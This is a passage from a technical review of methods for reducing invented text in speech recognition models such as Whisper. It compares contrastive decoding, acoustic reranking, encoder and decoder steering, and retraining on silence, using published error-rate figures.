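| "40", indistinct | 75 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "40", indistinct | 40 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Dose under a cough | 75 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dose under a cough | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the audio alone, the model would give "75" a probability of 60% and write the wrong dose. The contrast changes the result to "40", with a probability of 85%.

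Where the cough covers the speech, the two sets of scores are the same, so the contrast changes nothing and the model still gives "75" a probability of 92%. The subtraction also has no effect on an invented "thank you for watching" when the real recording is silent, because the recording then matches the silent reference.

The reason is easier to see with odds. If the scores with silence reflect only the prior, the formula gives:

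combined odds = prior odds × (support from the sound)^(1 + a)

When *a* is 1, contrastive decoding squares the support from the sound, so 8 to 1 becomes 64 to 1, but 1 to 1 stays the same. It can therefore amplify weak evidence, but where the sound provides no evidence, it can neither create any nor leave a gap.

Giving the sound more weight also amplifies misleading evidence. Suppose the context favours the correct word by 5 to 1, but a mumble makes the sound favour a wrong word by 3 to 1. Ordinary decoding picks the correct word, at odds of 5 to 3. Squaring the support from the sound changes the odds to 5 to 9, and the model picks the wrong word. The noise of a drill could cause the same kind of error if it happened to make "thank you" score higher than it would with silence.

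Whisper-CD (2026) uses contrastive decoding when Whisper transcribes long recordings. According to Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Whisper-CD compares the real audio with silence, noise and a time-shifted version of the audio. The noise and time-shifted references might help when the real audio is silent, since it would differ from at least one of them.

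### Does the contrast target hallucinations?

Much of the evidence on contrastive decoding for audio comes from questions about sounds rather than from transcription. Chang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio whether particular sounds were present in a clip. In one set of questions, the model correctly answered "no" for only 26.6% of the absent sounds. Contrastive decoding raised this to 66.6%. A further rule, which penalises "yes" at the first step if the audio has not made it sufficiently more likely, raised it to 85.8%. However, the model also correctly answered "yes" for fewer of the sounds that were present, 84.4% instead of 92.0%.

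In a test of a smaller model, Gemma 3n, on another set of questions, plain contrastive decoding at full strength raised the share of correct "no" answers from 47.0% to 84.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 66.2% to 55.7%. It had mostly made the model say "no" more often.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that improvements of this kind do not come from detecting hallucinations. They studied models that answer questions about images. The method is meant to push a model away from "yes" when an object is absent, but comparing each image with a noisy copy pushed 96.5% of one model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding the same number to the score for every question, regardless of the image, worked better than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

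They found a different explanation for the improvements in image descriptions. Contrastive methods usually include a rule that excludes improbable tokens, which makes random sampling behave more like always choosing the most probable token. The table shows how often one model's descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the picture.

| How the model chose words | Descriptions with a false object |
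|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2% |
| Random numbers in place of the contrast | 51.4% |
| Always the most probable token | 50.0% |

Whisper already chooses the most probable token by default, so it has nothing to gain from that part of the method.

The critique leaves the question open for audio. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared contrastive methods with a baseline that always chose the most probable token. Contrasting with a reference that had no audio still raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 69.6% to 82.7% on questions about voices and animal sounds, and from 45.1% to 54.3% on a harder benchmark. Two other models gained little, and some of their scores fell.

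Lin and colleagues explain the difference by the kinds of mistake each model made. Qwen2.5-Omni's mistakes were often claims to have received no audio, or answers labelled as guesses. The two most effective contrastive methods corrected 41% of the first kind and 34% of the second, but only 19% of wrong answers stated as fact. Almost all of Audio Flamingo 3's mistakes were of this last kind. An invented sentence in a transcript is more like a wrong answer stated as fact than a guess, so these results are not very encouraging for speech recognition.

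Soi and colleagues tested four contrastive methods on eight models, using their misleading questions about audio. Only one method, comparing the model's scores with and without the audio, lowered the overall hallucination rate for every model. The rate fell from 50.5% to 32.8% for Kimi-Audio, but only from 36.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had gained most in Lin and colleagues' tests. Although its overall rate barely changed, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on questions about what was in a clip fell from 37.2% to 25.2% for speech and rose from 50.6% to 64.4% for other sounds.

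The method also takes much more computation, because the model has to calculate two sets of scores for every token. Lin and colleagues recommend first checking a sample of a model's mistakes to see whether they are the kind that contrastive decoding tends to correct.

### Choosing among likely words

Kuang and colleagues' method, designed for speech LLMs, uses the audio in a more limited way. At each step, it keeps only tokens that are at least 55% as probable as the most probable one. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, it keeps the first two. It then scores each remaining token on how well it matches the part of the audio that the model is attending to, and writes the best match.

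To compute the second score, the method averages the audio vectors, weighted by attention in the last four layers, and passes the result through the model's usual output layer. This needs no silent reference or second run of the model. In Qwen3-ASR, the method changed only about 4% of tokens. Without the limit on candidates, choosing tokens by their match with the audio added more than 600 percentage points to the word error rate.

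The researchers collected 8,800 failures from four speech LLMs. The models had translated part of a sentence that mixed Chinese and English, obeyed an instruction such as "please translate" instead of transcribing it, repeated themselves, or left out most of the speech. With the new method, an automatic detector no longer flagged 3,997 of these cases, or 45%.

Most of those transcripts were still wrong, however. The researchers compared them with the correct text and counted a transcript as faithful if it had errors in at most 10% of its words and characters:

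| Outcome | Transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1,152 | 29% |
| Ordinary recognition errors | 2,080 | 52% |
| Still a hallucination | 765 | 19% |

The method therefore produced a faithful transcript for about 13% of the original failures. Among the transcripts that the detector did not flag, 51.5% were faithful for synthetic speech, compared with 17.3% for suites based on real recordings.

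The method had little effect on accuracy for ordinary speech, changing word error rates on English audiobooks by between −0.03 and +0.11 percentage points. But it can only choose among words to which the model already gives a high probability, so it can't help when none of those words was spoken. The tests did not include silence, so they don't show whether the method would stop a model from inserting words during a long pause.

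### Changing values inside the model

Another approach edits the numbers that pass through the recogniser, without retraining it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* does this in Whisper's encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of internal values as a longer list of features, most of which are zero. For large-v3, it turns 1,280 values into 10,240 features, of which 50 are nonzero at a time. Each feature is meant to represent something more specific than the original values do.

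The researchers trained a classifier on these features to predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's checks. They then picked the ten most informative features, moved each one away from the values associated with invented text, and converted the result back into ordinary encoder values. The table shows the effect on large-v3. The Mandarin figures are character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

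| Where the researchers edited the encoder | Non-speech clips treated as speech | English, clean | English, difficult | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
| Layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

Editing a second layer is hard to justify because it lowered the hallucination rate by less than two percentage points but raised the error rate on English by more than half. Editing only the last layer is a reasonable compromise for English, but both edits make Whisper nearly useless for Mandarin.

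The researchers suspect that the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. Even without changing any features, passing the encoder's values through the autoencoder raised the Mandarin error rate to 19%, averaged over the layers. An autoencoder trained on more languages might raise the error rate less.

This study counts every clip as a hallucination, regardless of the text produced, unless the clip fails both Whisper's no-speech check and its log-probability check. The improvement could disappear in software that doesn't use these checks.

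#### Gated projection

The projection method from the first table edits the decoder instead. To find out what to remove, the researchers collected the decoder's internal values for two groups of non-speech clips, those for which Whisper wrote text and those for which it correctly wrote nothing. They subtracted one set from the other and found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. For a single direction b with a length of 1, the method changes the decoder's values h as follows:

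new h = h − a × (h · b) × b

Here a is the strength of the edit, and h · b measures how far h points in the direction b. If h had only two values, 3 and 4, and b pointed along the first, an edit at full strength would leave 0 and 4, and an edit at half strength would leave 1.5 and 4. For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions from layer 28 at full strength.

The edit raises the probability of the no-speech token, so Whisper's own check rejects more clips. It also affects the transcription of real speech, so the gated version first transcribes each clip normally and repeats the transcription with the edit only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

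Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the recording contains no speech. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips have none. Based on the averages in the first table, gated projection would remove invented text from about 22 of them. It would also discard about 27 of the 950 clips with speech, if the speech resembled clean audiobooks. At these rates, it would remove invented text from more clips than it wrongly discarded only if more than about 6% of all clips contained no speech.

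The share of speech clips lost also varies between models. For the small version of Whisper, the gated method discarded 0.4% of clean speech clips and 2.6% of difficult ones. For the medium version, it discarded 4.1% and 10.0%.

The researchers suggest keeping rejected clips and flagging them for another transcription or a person to check. This would preserve any speech in them but give the checker more work. The directions they found in one collection of sounds also worked on two others, but none of the clips used to find or test them contained speech, so the method may do nothing about words invented in the middle of a mumbled sentence.

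### Training on silence and speech together

Retraining can make Whisper write much less, including when there is speech to transcribe. A Malay version of turbo, whose developers had included non-speech audio in its training data, wrote words for 16.7% of Zolkepli's room-tone clips, compared with 59.5% for the original turbo. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken stock phrases, down from 68.0%, and wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that the model became less likely to write anything, rather than learning to recognise silence.

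The comparison does not prove this, because the developers also specialised the model in Malay and 92% of the synthetic phrases are in languages other than English. Another Malay version of Whisper wrote words on far more of the room-tone clips (35.7%), yet it recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%). Specialising in one language could therefore account for much of the loss.

Zolkepli's own experiment is more informative. Zolkepli trained large-v3 in 33 ways, each time with and without 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying the stock phrases. The rest of the data was the same, mostly noise, music and other audio with empty transcripts. When the clips were included, the model had examples where "thank you for watching" was right as well as examples where it was wrong, and had to use the sound to tell them apart.

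Adding the spoken phrases reduced the number of words output for real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs. It also improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs and accuracy across 58 languages in 31 pairs. The median improvement was 12 percentage points for recordings without speech and 19 points for spoken phrases.

The table shows the pair that includes Zolkepli's preferred model. The last column is a character error rate averaged over the 58 languages.

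| Version of large-v3 | Recordings without speech that got words | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The preferred model also wrote words on only one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%), compared with 26 for the original. But room tone is the easy case, and on real recordings without speech this model still invented text almost half the time. The version trained without spoken phrases invented text much less often, but it lost about a quarter of the phrases that the original recovered. This was one of only two pairs in which adding the phrases made the model invent text more often.

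Every retrained model did worse than the original on average across the 58 languages. An English test wouldn't have shown this, because most of the models stayed close to the original's word error rate on English audiobooks. The average includes languages such as Amharic and Khmer that Whisper could barely transcribe even before retraining, so the damage will vary by language. Zolkepli doesn't know whether longer training would repair it.

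It is also unclear how much the choice of stock phrases mattered. Adding clips of them reduced the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, and Zolkepli regards this reduction as part of how the method works. But adding the same number of clips of other speech might have helped as well, and only a test with such clips could show whether the stock phrases have a special effect.

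The 82.7% may also be too optimistic. The test phrases came from the same synthetic voices as the training phrases, and Zolkepli acknowledges that a model could learn something about the voice generator. Zolkepli also chose the best of 66 models based on their benchmark results, so that model's results on new recordings could be somewhat worse.

### Giving the decoder better access to the sound

Yan and colleagues tried changing the design of a speech LLM after finding that their basic model attended little to the audio when it output words that weren't spoken. The new version, AudioSLM, adds a cross-attention layer to every block of the language model, giving each block direct access to the audio. A CTC module also helps filter the audio before it reaches the language model.

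Both versions were trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. Inserted words fell from 3.69% to 0.74% of the words in the reference transcript, while the share of correct words fell only slightly, from 94.58% to 94.16%. The word error rate fell from 9.1% to 6.6%. Insertions rose to 3.50% without the cross-attention layers but only to 1.52% without the CTC filter, so the cross-attention layers seem to have mattered most.

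Yan and colleagues also report that a "hallucination error rate" fell from 52.01% to 8.69%. They define it as hallucinated tokens divided by reference tokens, and they treat hallucinations as a kind of insertion. By that definition, the rate should be far below 52%, since all insertions together come to 3.69%. They must have calculated something else, so the insertion rates are easier to interpret.

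The same measure rose from 8.69% to 12.76% when AudioSLM used larger language models, although the word error rate fell from 6.6% to 4.7%. This fits the worry that a stronger prior leads to more invention, but the evidence is weak because the measure is not clearly defined. The tests also used only audiobooks, which contain few long pauses.

### Training a recogniser to leave a gap

Zolkepli's training data teaches a model to write nothing when nobody is speaking. But if a cough hides the dose in a spoken sentence, an empty transcript would also be wrong. The best output would be the rest of the sentence with a marker such as "[inaudible]" in place of the number.

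A developer could create training examples by covering random words with noise and replacing them with the marker in the transcript. These examples alone might teach the model to write the marker whenever there is noise, much as training on silence alone can make a model write too little. The data would also need recordings in which the word is still audible over the same noise. Synthetic noise would not teach the model enough about mumbling, but transcripts in which professional typists have marked unclear words could supply real examples.

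A recogniser that used the marker too often would also leave out words it could have transcribed correctly. Suppose that a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as a gap. Writing the dose is then worthwhile only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. A rule based on the confidence score would leave a gap for both of the doses that scored 0.80, the "75" under the cough and the audible "40". It would be more useful to print the "40" with a warning and leave a gap only for the cough.

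To test such a recogniser, researchers could silence or cover numbers in recordings, as Lebryk and colleagues did, and count how often it writes the marker instead of a number. They would also have to count how often it writes the marker for numbers that listeners can hear.
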